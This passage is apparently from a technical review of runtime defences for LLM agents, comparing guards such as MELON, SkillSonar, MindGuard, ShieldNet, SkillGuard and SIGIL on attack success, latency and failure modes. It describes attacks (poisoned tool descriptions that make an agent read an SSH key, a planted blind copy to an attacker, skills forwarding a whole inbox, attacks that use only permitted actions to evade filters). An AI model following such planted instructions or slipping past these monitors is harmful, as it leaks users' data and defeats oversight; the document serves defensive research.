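The method is most likely to raise false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the request is "do the tasks on my to-do list", the list may lead the masked run to make the same calls. The login in the "ToolFence" example could also raise a false alarm, because the website's email contains instructions for the agent to fetch a code and enter it.

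The cache could also cause false alarms, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it adds none, because a cached call comes from an instruction in the tool results. Suppose a planted instruction says to email a report to an attacker, and the agent ignores it and emails the report to the colleague the user named. The two calls differ only in the address, so their similarity could still exceed the threshold.

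### Why MELON is less suited to tool poisoning

The instructions in a poisoned tool description often depend on the user's request. In the SSH example, the instruction was to read the key before creating a directory. In the masked run, the user hasn't asked for a directory, so the model has no reason to read the key. The model reads it in the original run, MELON finds no matching call in the masked run, and so the attack goes through.

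An attack that changes an argument has the same advantage. If a poisoned description contains an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address, the instruction takes effect only when the model has another reason to send an email. That reason comes from the user's request, which MELON has hidden.

The comparison in the MindGuard paper fits this explanation. MELON's false-positive rate was close to MindGuard's, but MELON caught only half as many poisoned calls, so its main problem was missed attacks. The published rates imply that about half of MELON's alarms were real. The comparison isn't independent, since the paper introduces MindGuard, and it tested MELON on a type of attack MELON wasn't designed for.

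### Defense-as-Skill: a guard in the agent's own context

Auto mode and MELON both judge a call in a separate model run. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the guard's instructions to the agent itself. The guard, SkillSonar, is a skill that the agent loads alongside the skills it needs for its task. It instructs the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's request, then allow a routine action, narrow or replan a doubtful one, ask the user about a risky one, and refuse anything clearly outside the task.

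This lets a user install SkillSonar without changing the agent's software, and read and edit its rules. Yang and colleagues also improved the rules automatically, using a language model to rewrite them in response to failed tests and a search procedure to choose which versions to develop further.

They built a test set of 206 malicious skills from six families of risk, paired with ordinary tasks. They held two families out of the search to test SkillSonar on unfamiliar attacks. The next table gives the results in Claude Code with GLM-5 as the agent's model, averaged over ten runs. The task score measures how well the agent completed the user's task despite the malicious skill.

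| Defence | Attack success, familiar risks | Attack success, unfamiliar risks | Task score, familiar risks | Task score, unfamiliar risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.6% | 0.811 | 0.839 |
| Safety paragraph in the system prompt | 41.4% | 48.9% | 0.783 | 0.807 |
| Claude Code's AcceptEdits setting | 12.2% | 7.3% | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% | 11.5% | 0.779 | 0.715 |

SkillSonar prevented most of the attacks. On familiar risks, it was about as safe as AcceptEdits, a built-in permission setting, and interfered less with the user's task. On unfamiliar risks, AcceptEdits allowed fewer attacks than SkillSonar and had the same task score.

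The results also varied with the model. With GPT-5.4, SkillSonar reduced attack success on familiar risks from 58.8% to 1.9%, but the task score fell from 0.731 to 0.533. On SkillSafetyBench, a test set from another team, attacks still succeeded 52.9% of the time with SkillSonar, compared with 93.3% without a guard.

### What is lost when guard and agent share a context

A guard in the agent's context works only if the agent uses it. In the main tests, the prompt told the agent to call SkillSonar first. When Yang and colleagues left this instruction out, attack success rose to 40.0% on familiar risks and 58.2% on unfamiliar ones, not much better than with no guard. Agents normally choose skills that match the user's task, so they have little reason to choose a safety skill when asked to tidy up some files.

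Even with the instruction, nothing in SkillSonar forces the agent to obey. If the agent misapplies a rule or ignores it, the call will go through. Auto mode's judge runs outside the agent, so a call it blocks doesn't run, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

The malicious skill is also in the same context as the guard, so its text might mislead the guard, for example with a claim that the user has already approved an action or that a suspicious step is part of the normal procedure. Auto mode withholds this text from its judge for that reason. But SkillSonar can use information that the judge lacks. The agent has read the skill and the tool results, so it may be able to tell that an email address came from the skill and not from the user.

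Yang and colleagues tested SkillSonar against an adaptive attacker by letting an attacking agent revise the malicious skills three times against the finished guard. Attacks then succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% when the attacker developed them against an agent with no guard. SkillSonar helped least against skills that misrepresented what they did, where the attack success rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. This may be because the agent relied on the skill's description of itself, though the test didn't isolate the cause.

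A separate judge isn't always better, however. Yang and colleagues also tested one, TS-Guard, which checks each call against the request and the history. Attacks still succeeded 41.2% of the time on familiar risks and 49.2% on unfamiliar ones, although these figures come from a single run. The researchers did not test auto mode or MELON, so their results don't show how much protection a user would lose by choosing SkillSonar over either one.

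## What the checks cost in time, computing and access

An agent has to wait for each check before its tool call can run, so small delays can add up over a long task. Having a language model write an explanation takes far longer than having it produce a score, because it can read its input tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time.

*SingGuard-NSFA* reports that its four models take 45 to 57 milliseconds (ms) on average when they give only probabilities, and 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when they write out an analysis. Extra risk categories add almost no time because all the classifiers use the same hidden state. When the researchers copied the smallest model's five request classifiers until there were 50,000, the time rose only from 45 to 54 ms.

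The next table shows the time, computing and access that the main systems require. The A100 is an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| System | What it reads | Extra model runs | Measured latency | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | Attention as the agent writes the call | None | Under 1 s and under 5% extra (one 80 GB A100, 7B to 14B models) | Attention weights of the agent's own model |
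| SingGuard-NSFA, probabilities | Hidden states of a guard model | One per text, with no written output | 45 to 57 ms (one A100, 0.8B to 9B) | The text to check |
| SingGuard-NSFA, written analysis | The same text | One per text, with written output | 3.6 to 7.2 s (same hardware and models) | The text to check |
| Governed MCP | A model's scores for the next word | One per call, with no written output | 332 to 556 ms (desktop processor, 7B to 8B) | The call, and a model whose scores the host can read |
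| Llama Guard 3 as a separate classifier | The text of the action | One per check, with a short written verdict | 851 to 1,142 ms (same desktop, 8B) | The text to check |
| MELON | Tool calls from two runs | One per step | Depends on the agent's model | Permission to run the agent's model twice |
| Claude Code's auto mode | User's messages and tool calls | One per checked call, two if the first stage flags it | No figure in seconds | Any capable model as judge |
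| RouteGuard | Attention and hidden states of a screening model | One per probe prompt for each skill | Not reported | An open-weight model |
| STARS | Request, call and session record | None | Not reported | A host that records the session |

The times come from different machines and inputs, so they don't show which system is fastest.

MindGuard needs no extra tokens because it reuses the attention from the agent's own run. Wang and colleagues put the extra time at less than 5%, but this percentage depends on the agent's speed. A one-second check would add 5% to a call that took the agent 20 seconds, while a half-second check would add 25% to a call that took 2 seconds.

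Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on tokens, cost and latency. Most calls need only the quick first stage. When a call reaches the second stage, the judge can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing of the input. This saves reading time, but the judge still has to write out its reasoning.

### Three figures for one check

In Governed MCP, the reported latency depended heavily on what the developer timed. The first version of the paper gave 65 ms, but that was the time for one token, not a whole check, and Son later corrected it. He then timed 150 checks on each of three models, using ordinary software on a desktop computer, and got averages of 332 to 556 ms. On the same machine, Llama Guard 3 took 851 or 1,142 ms, depending on how much its weights were compressed. These times fit his estimate of about 1 second for a separate classifier.

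But the gateway runs inside Anima OS, where the check averaged 2.6 seconds on a different set of prompts. Anima OS reads a prompt one token at a time instead of in parallel, which takes about 79 ms per token. These figures imply that the prompts averaged only about 33 tokens. At that speed, checking a call that writes a 1,000-token file would take about 79 seconds.

Checking a call against the gateway's fixed rules and logging it took 11 microseconds. STARS also scores calls with fixed rules, so its arithmetic is probably fast too, but the host would still have to collect the evidence for scoring. The STARS paper reports no latency.

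### Estimating the cost of RouteGuard

Xiao and colleagues also report no latency, but the number of probe prompts and the length of the skill largely determine RouteGuard's cost:

tokens read = number of probe prompts × (system prompt and request + skill + probe prompt and reply)

Suppose RouteGuard uses four probe prompts, as in Yu and colleagues' test. If the system prompt and request have 1,000 tokens, the skill has 5,000, and each probe prompt and its reply total 100, the model processes 4 × 6,100 = 24,400 tokens. Since the probe prompt comes after the skill, the model could cache its computation for the first 6,000 tokens and reuse it, reducing the total to 6,000 + 4 × 100 = 6,400.

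A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so screening 24,400 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B would take about 390 trillion operations. An A100 running at half its peak speed does about 156 trillion a second, so the screening would take about 2.5 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with reuse. Qwen3-32B would take about four times as long. These estimates leave out the time needed to extract the attention weights.

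A few seconds is acceptable if RouteGuard runs once, when the user installs the skill. But its input also includes the user's request, placed before the skill, so the model's saved computation on the skill can't be reused when the request changes. Rechecking 20 installed skills would take about 13 seconds per request on Llama-3.1-8B, even with reuse across probe prompts.

### A task with 40 tool calls

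Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one after another. A check that takes 50 ms adds 2 seconds to the task, and a check that takes 1 second adds 40. For a two-stage check, the added time is:

added time = calls × (time of first stage + share escalated × time of second stage)

If an agent makes 40 tool calls, and the first stage takes 50 ms per call and escalates 5% of calls to a second stage that takes 1 second, the checks add 40 × (0.05 + 0.05 × 1) = 4 seconds. The second stage runs on two of the 40 calls but accounts for half of the delay.

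False alarms therefore add delay even if the second stage corrects them. The SingGuard-NSFA paper recommends using the probabilities for live traffic and the written analysis for flagged cases that need human review. Suppose an operator instead made the agent wait for the written analysis whenever the probabilities raised an alarm. At the slowest published times, 57 ms for the probabilities and 7.2 seconds for the analysis, the checks would add 17 seconds to a task of 40 harmless calls if the first stage flagged 5% of them, and 109 seconds if it flagged 37%. The largest model's false-positive rate was 5% on its developers' own requests and 37% on requests adapted from other benchmarks.

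In Anthropic's test, the first stage of auto mode flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, which would then need the slow stage. The share in real use would often be lower, because file reads and edits inside the project skip the judge. Anthropic cites lower latency as a reason for exempting those edits.

### Why slow outliers matter more than averages

Suppose 99% of checks take 50 ms and 1% take 10 seconds. The average is only 0.15 seconds, but a task with 40 calls has a 33% chance of at least one 10-second stall, which the user will notice far more than the fast checks. If the host waits only 1 second for an answer, the slow checks will also miss the deadline.

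The published latencies for MindGuard, SingGuard-NSFA and Governed MCP are averages, so an operator can't tell from them how often this would happen. An operator needs to know the time within which, say, 99% or 99.9% of checks finish, measured with realistic inputs and many agents running.

Queues are one cause of slow checks. SingGuard-NSFA timed one text at a time, so its figures exclude time spent in a queue. In Governed MCP, all agents share one model, which handles one job at a time in order of arrival. At 358 ms per check, it can process about 2.8 calls a second. If ten agents propose a call at the same moment, the last one waits 3.6 seconds for its verdict, and with 100 agents it waits 36 seconds. Son points out that this rate is unlikely to delay a single agent, whose model takes seconds over each step, but becomes a bottleneck when many agents share the model.

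### What can run in parallel with the agent

Some checks need not delay the agent. The host can screen skills and tool descriptions before a task begins, and it can check the user's request while the agent's model plans. MELON's masked run needs only the tool results, so it can run alongside the original run. The step then takes as long as the slower run plus the comparison, although both runs still use computing. If an agent proposes several independent calls at once, the host can check them together.

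A check on a complete tool call can't start until the model has written all the arguments. To save time, the host could run a local file read during the check and withhold the result from the agent until the call passes. It can't safely do this with a call that deletes a file or sends a message, because the check might finish too late to prevent the harm. Even requesting a web page during the check is risky, because the address can carry stolen data.

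Auto mode makes the agent wait a second time, after the call has run, while its detector scans the result.

### The memory cost of attention

A detector that reads attention weights may also prevent the host from using fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, which many systems use to run language models. These kernels compute the weights for a small block of tokens, use them immediately and discard them, so the full table of weights is never stored in memory. Because the detector needs part of that table, the host must either use a slower routine that stores the weights or recompute the relevant ones.

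The memory needed depends on how much the host keeps. Take a model with 40 layers and 32 heads that writes a 50-token call from a context of 20,000 tokens:

40 × 32 × 50 × 20,000 = 1.28 billion weights

At two bytes each, the attention weights for one call take up about 2.6 GB. Thirty agents writing calls at the same time would need 77 GB, nearly filling an 80 GB A100 before counting the model itself. If the host averages the attention heads within each layer as it goes, each call needs only 80 MB. MindGuard also combines the layers into one table, so keeping a running total across layers could reduce this to 2 MB.

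The table would grow to about 1 TB if a careless implementation stored the weights for every token in the context instead of only the 50 tokens of the call. MindGuard's low overhead therefore depends on how the host collects the weights. The published 5% overhead includes the slowdown from giving up a fast kernel only if the unguarded agent in the comparison was using one.

Collecting hidden states adds much less overhead, because the model computes them anyway and fast kernels don't discard them. In Qwen3-4B, a probe that reads only the last token at one layer needs a single hidden state of 2,560 numbers, which takes up about 5 KB.

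### Who can use each method

MindGuard has to read the attention of the model that writes the tool call. An organisation can do this if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and a provider can do it for its own closed models. A customer who uses a closed model through an online service normally receives only the output. Wang and colleagues expect the main users to be providers, who they suggest could offer MindGuard as an added service.

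RouteGuard, TACIT and SingGuard-NSFA also read internal signals, but can read them from a separate model that the defender runs. They can therefore help protect an agent built on a closed model, as long as the defender has the relevant text. However, the signals show how the guard's model responds to the text, and the agent's model may respond differently.

Checks on the tool call itself work with any agent model. A customer could build a judge like the one in auto mode, or run MELON by paying for a second request at each step. But the host has to give the check the information it needs and hold the call until the check finishes.

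In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, an organisation can connect an outside security system that the agent contacts before every tool call. According to Microsoft, the agent sends the user's latest message, recent chat history, outputs of earlier tools, the proposed call and the agent's reason for choosing that tool. It doesn't send attention weights or hidden states, so an outside provider couldn't run MindGuard there.

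In an example from Microsoft's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent's proposed call uses the address that an earlier tool looked up, but also adds a blind copy to "hacker@evil.com". The security system can detect the extra recipient because it receives both the lookup result and the call's full arguments. Unlike auto mode's judge, it also receives the agent's reasoning. Sharing this data creates a privacy risk, as the security provider may process and store it in another region.

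### When the check doesn't answer

A host needs a rule for checks that fail or take too long. It can fail open, letting the call run, or fail closed, blocking it.

Copilot Studio waits one second for a decision on a tool call. Microsoft's setup guide, which covers a preview version of the feature, says administrators can choose whether a late reply or an error blocks the request or lets the agent continue, which is the default. However, a note in the same guide says the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and the developer documentation also treats a late reply as permission. Neither passage mentions the blocking option.

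CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a security product that connects to the service, says the agent follows the configured setting, so Microsoft's other two passages probably describe only the default. An administrator who relies on blocking should still test it with a deliberately slow reply.

The one-second limit has to cover network travel and queues as well as the check itself. On an A100, SingGuard-NSFA would produce its probabilities with plenty of time left, but its written analysis would be several seconds late. A guard that took 358 ms would leave about 640 ms for network travel and queues. Llama Guard 3, at 1,142 ms, would miss the deadline on average, and under the default setting most of its verdicts would arrive after the tool had started to run. A guard this slow might stop very few attacks even if it scored well in an accuracy test.

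Suppose 1% of checks are late and an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. If the host fails open, 100 calls a day run without a verdict. If the delays are random, one of these calls is malicious every ten days on average, but an attacker who could cause the delays would get more through. If the host fails closed, it blocks the 100 late calls, nearly all of them harmless. In Copilot Studio, a block stops the agent and notifies the user, so about a third of 40-call tasks would end early.

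Governed MCP fails closed, so if its model is unavailable, every agent on the system loses access to its tools until the model recovers. A host could instead set the rule by possible harm, allowing local reads but holding payments, deletions and outgoing messages until the check finishes or a person decides. Copilot Studio administrators configure the check for each environment, a workspace that can contain several agents. They could put agents with dangerous tools in a separate environment that blocks calls when the check is late, and keep the default for the rest.

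## What runtime checks miss

A check that finishes in time can still miss an attack, because it evaluates only the input it receives. Some failures therefore affect several systems at once, and most of these failures need a different kind of control.

### Malicious code behind a normal tool call

MindGuard, STARS, MELON and auto mode's judge all examine a call before it runs. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that begins once the call is running. The attacker changes a tool's code, or a software package the tool uses, without changing the tool's description, inputs or outputs. In one example, a user asks for the time in Kolkata and the tool returns the right answer. Meanwhile, its code sends dozens of requests to another device on the network to copy that device's configuration. A language model that reviewed the session classified it as harmless.

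ShieldNet looks for such attacks in the network traffic that a tool produces. A proxy on the same machine decrypts the agent's web traffic, and a recorder captures the raw packets. ShieldNet converts both into a list of timed events, such as domain lookups and web requests. A small language model, trained on about 6,000 examples, then labels the list as harmless or as a particular type of attack. In live use, it checks the latest 100 events after every 50 new packets.

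To test this, Yuan and colleagues inserted attack scripts into the code of real MCP servers. They took 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and applied them across 109 servers with 984 tools. The table gives results for individual traffic recordings:

| Detector | What it reads | Harmless cases flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.1% | 0.023 |
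| GPT-4.1 | Network events | 17.3% | 0.854 |
| Safe-NID, an intrusion detector | Network traffic | 100% | 0.974 |
| ShieldNet | Network events | 0.8% | 0.995 |

Safe-NID flagged everything and still had an F1 of 0.974, because about 95% of the recordings contain an attack. The false-positive rate is therefore more informative than F1 here. Together, the F1 scores and false-positive rates imply that ShieldNet caught about 99% of the attacks, while GPT-4.1, working from the inputs and outputs, caught about 1%. If agents made 10,000 calls a day, ShieldNet would still raise about 80 false alarms a day.

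These results may overstate how well ShieldNet detects attacks. Each attack script also sent a harmless test signal, such as a ping, so the researchers could confirm it had run. The published trace for the Kolkata example contains a ping alongside the attack traffic. If these signals stayed in the training and test data, ShieldNet may have learned to recognise them instead of the attacks.

ShieldNet added about 21% to the running time. It also depends on decryption. Without decryption, the share of harmless tools it flagged rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because ordinary encrypted traffic looked like data theft. An operator therefore has to accept a proxy that can read all the agent's web traffic, including the user's conversation with the model.

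A short transfer could finish before ShieldNet raises an alarm. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ShieldNet also can't detect purely local damage, such as a deleted file. CAPER's trial runs can catch some of this damage, but neither method can reveal what a tool does on somebody else's server.

### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

If an agent is allowed to read a confidential note and write to a shared file, it can leak the note by copying the text into the file, without making a forbidden call.

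*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested this with real MCP servers. A controller checked each call against grants, which record who may use which tool on which resource. In scripted tests, two separately built controllers blocked all 18 rule-breaking attacks, including reused approvals and calls without a grant, and let all 25 legitimate tasks finish. But the grants made no difference when the agent passed a secret as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination.

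Liu compared grants with two stronger controls. The first, a session budget, stops the agent from sending anything to restricted destinations once it has read something sensitive. The second keeps the sensitive text in the controller and gives the agent only a reference to it, called a handle. The agent can pass the handle on, but the controller releases the text only to destinations allowed to receive that kind of data.

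| What the agent tries to do | Grants alone | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret into a permitted file that shouldn't hold secrets | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret into a private file that may hold it | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
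| Send a secret it already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The session budget prevents leaks but also refuses legitimate work. Handles interfere less, but they can't protect a secret that the agent already has in plain text, such as one the user typed. In another test, they stopped the agent from showing a classified note to a user with a legitimate reason to see it. All three controls failed when nobody had labelled the secret correctly. Handles added only 0.1 to 0.3 ms to a file copy that took 2.3 ms, so speed was not an obstacle.

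A check that compares each tool call with the user's request could catch some of these leaks, because the user never asked for the copy. But auto mode's judge doesn't receive tool results, so it can't compare an outgoing message with the note the agent has just read. It might detect a password in the message, but a paragraph from a confidential report could look like ordinary text. MindGuard doesn't trace tool results either.

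The leaks Liu describes take only two steps, a read and a write. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents became less safe as tasks grew longer and involved more servers. In such tasks, it is harder to judge calls one at a time because the relevant read may have happened many calls earlier.

Grants are still useful when an attack needs a call that the task doesn't. On 24 AgentDojo tasks, a DeepSeek model carried out the attacker's goal four times without a controller. With grants, it made ten calls towards the attacker's goals, and the controllers blocked all ten. However, strict grants also blocked ordinary variations, such as a different event title. In a follow-up with three other models and no planted instructions, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without a controller, 60 of 68 with one controller and 59 of 67 with the other.

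### Fixed permissions for skills: SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies permission rules to skills, much as a phone does to apps. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do, such as read files or send data to a website. SkillGuard matches each tool call to a permission and blocks the call if the current policy doesn't allow it. A shell command can do many things at once, so a language model first reads the command and any scripts it runs to work out which permissions they need.

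If a line planted in a document-editing skill leads to a script that uploads the user's file, SkillGuard blocks the script because it needs to send data to the web, which the skill's manifest doesn't allow.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 cases from Skill-Inject in three coding agents. Each case had a contextual version of the attack, which blends in with the skill, and an obvious one. The figures show the change when they turned SkillGuard on:

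| Agent | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% to 54% | 56% to 36% | 92.9% to 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24% to 6% | 48% to 14% | 97.6% to 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4% to 2% | 6% to 4% | 70.7% to 70.7% |

Across the three agents, SkillGuard reduced successful contextual attacks from 53 to 31 out of 150, and obvious ones from 55 to 27. More than half of the contextual attacks that worked without SkillGuard still worked with it, as did about half of the obvious ones. SkillGuard used about 25% more tokens. The average run rose from 190 to 365 seconds in Codex CLI but fell from 338 to 193 in Claude Code, which tended to stop after a block.

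Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill already had. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill needs permission to send email, so SkillGuard couldn't distinguish this from normal use. Another was an instruction for the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting each skill to particular web addresses. That could stop some data thefts, but not the changes to the document.

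The test may understate the protection, because it approved every permission a skill declared, and a real user might have refused some. But it also favored the defense, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from clean versions of the skills. In a marketplace, the skill's author might write the manifest, and a malicious author could declare whatever permissions the attack needed. A reviewer would have to notice that a document editor has no reason to send data to the web.

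### Skills that change after approval

RouteGuard, LatentTriad and Runtime Skill Audit assess a skill as it was at the time of the check. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system that ties approval to one exact version of a skill. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

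In SIGIL, a committee of auditors reviews each skill. A registry designed to reveal any later change stores the approved version, or its hash, along with the audit report and a list of permissions. When an agent needs the skill, a loader checks it against this record and refuses to load it if it doesn't match. An update counts as a new skill and needs another audit, while the old version remains available.

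The researchers took 50 clean skills and altered each in five ways. The loader's hash check blocked all 250 altered copies, as it should. When the researchers submitted the altered skills as new versions, the audit rejected 95.1% of them. The hash check can stop a secret change, but only the audit can stop a malicious update that the skill's author submits openly.

The audit's accuracy depends on its methods. Shen and colleagues combined six methods with equal votes and tested them on 1,079 skills, of which 779 were malicious. The combination missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones. Some of the methods were scanners, and the researchers had also used scanner results to find candidate malicious skills. They reviewed the labels by hand but warn that this overlap could bias the results.

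Loading a skill took 52 to 158 ms on average, depending on the type of registry. Nearly all of that time was spent fetching the record, and the local checks took less than half a millisecond. The delay occurs once for each skill an agent loads, not for each tool call.

SIGIL works only if the agent can't load skills any other way. The hash also doesn't cover instructions that a skill downloads while it runs, so their author can still change them after the audit. For tool descriptions, Rostamzadeh and colleagues point to MCP-Scan, a scanner that can pin trusted tools so that later changes can be detected. But pinning a description doesn't show whether the provider has changed the code on its server.

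SIGIL also tries to stop one skill from exploiting another's access. If an agent loads several skills for one request, it can use only the permissions they all share unless the user approves more. Shen and colleagues report that this stopped 90.2% of attacks in a test with 33 malicious skills, but they describe only one miss, and one miss in 33 would mean a 97% success rate. They also acknowledge that permission limits don't stop skills from misleading the agent through the text they share.

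### Unfamiliar tasks and attacks

Trained detectors often do worse on unfamiliar data, as TACIT and LatentTriad did. ShieldNet held up much better. On types of server absent from its training data, it flagged 2.6% of harmless tools, compared with 2.0% on familiar types. On three attack techniques it hadn't seen, its F1 scores ranged from 0.949 to 0.982. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the detector having learned what harmless traffic looks like. Another possible explanation is that the detector recognized the test signal, which the unfamiliar attacks also sent.

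Attacks can also fail on new tasks, which makes a defence look better than it is. Liu chose the two types of planted text that worked best on a small set of development tasks, but one of them never succeeded on the 24 test tasks, even without a controller. One of the two models also never attempted an attacker's goal, although it received the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions. A test in which no attack succeeds is therefore meaningful only if the same attacks succeed without the defence.

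Grants and hash checks have no training data, so they avoid this problem, but they work only if someone has written the right rule or approved the right file. Before letting a trained detector block anything, an operator can run it on the organisation's own traffic and count the false alarms.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that attackers could adapt to and defeat most of the published defences it tested. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text could make guards that reason in writing produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

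Few of the systems with published tests have faced an attacker who knew how they worked:

| System | Tested by an attacker who knew the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSonar | Yes, over three rounds of revision | 22.9% of attacks succeeded, against 45.1% for attacks developed without a guard and run without one |
| Grants and handles (Liu) | Partly: a model revised the planted text after a failed attempt | No model attempted the attacker's goal, so the test didn't measure blocking |
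| MindGuard | Partly: rewording, but no search for text that evades it | Remained effective, according to its developers |
| SIGIL | Only in a simulation of dishonest auditors | Audit accuracy improved over 100 rounds with up to 40% dishonest auditors |
| Runtime Skill Audit | No, the attacks were optimised against other scanners | Caught 19 or 20 of 20 rewritten skills |
| CAPER | No test with scripts that detect the trial run | None |
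| ShieldNet | Not in the main experiments | None |
| RouteGuard, TACIT, SkillGuard | No | None |

SkillSonar has the clearest result in the table, but more than a fifth of the attacks still got through. Controls that don't interpret the attacker's text are harder to fool by rewording. A hash check gives the same result however persuasive a skill's text is, and a planted instruction can't create a grant. An attacker who knows about these controls would look for an attack that uses permitted actions, as the email attack on SkillGuard did.

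### Filters as one layer of defence

Attention detectors, probes and judge models all estimate whether something is malicious, and they can be wrong. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that no single point of defence is enough, because different parties control an agent's model, host, servers and marketplace. An attack can also enter at one point and be visible only at another. For example, a tool may behave well during a marketplace review and turn malicious later, when only the host can detect it.

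One comparison of 13 defences with 49 types of attack found uneven coverage. It rated 11 of the 13 as addressing tool poisoning, but only one as addressing an attacker who intercepts messages between the agent and a server. These ratings rest on the researchers' judgement of what each design could cover, not on tests, and some are debatable. For example, MindGuard is rated as covering poisoned memory, although its developers have only suggested adding stored memory to its graph.

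Filters and fixed rules can each catch attacks that the other misses. A judge that read the user's request could have flagged the email skill for forwarding the whole inbox, which nobody had asked it to do. A fixed rule, such as a network block, can stop a theft that a judge has allowed.

A second filter helps only if it catches attacks the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless calls. If their errors are independent, 4% of attacks get past both, and together they flag nearly 10% of harmless calls. If they always miss the same attacks, the second filter stops no additional attacks but can still add false alarms. This happens when the harm is in a tool's code, because every filter that reads only the call will miss it.

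The case against relying on filters is that an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Published miss rates are often higher. Auto mode's judge misses 17% of overeager actions, and STARS misses nearly half of held-out attacks, even under its stricter policy.

A filter is also a new target for attackers. If planted text makes a guard reason for too long, the host again has to fail open or fail closed. Zhou and colleagues found that a fixed limit on the guard's output doesn't remove that choice.

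In the SSH example, an operator could prevent the theft, even if a filter missed the poisoned description, by making the key file unreadable to the agent and its tools. But if the agent needs the key to log in to a server, the operator can't block access completely. A handle could let a trusted login tool use the key without showing it to the model, and a network rule could limit where that tool connects. A filter could still help judge whether the user had asked the agent to log in.
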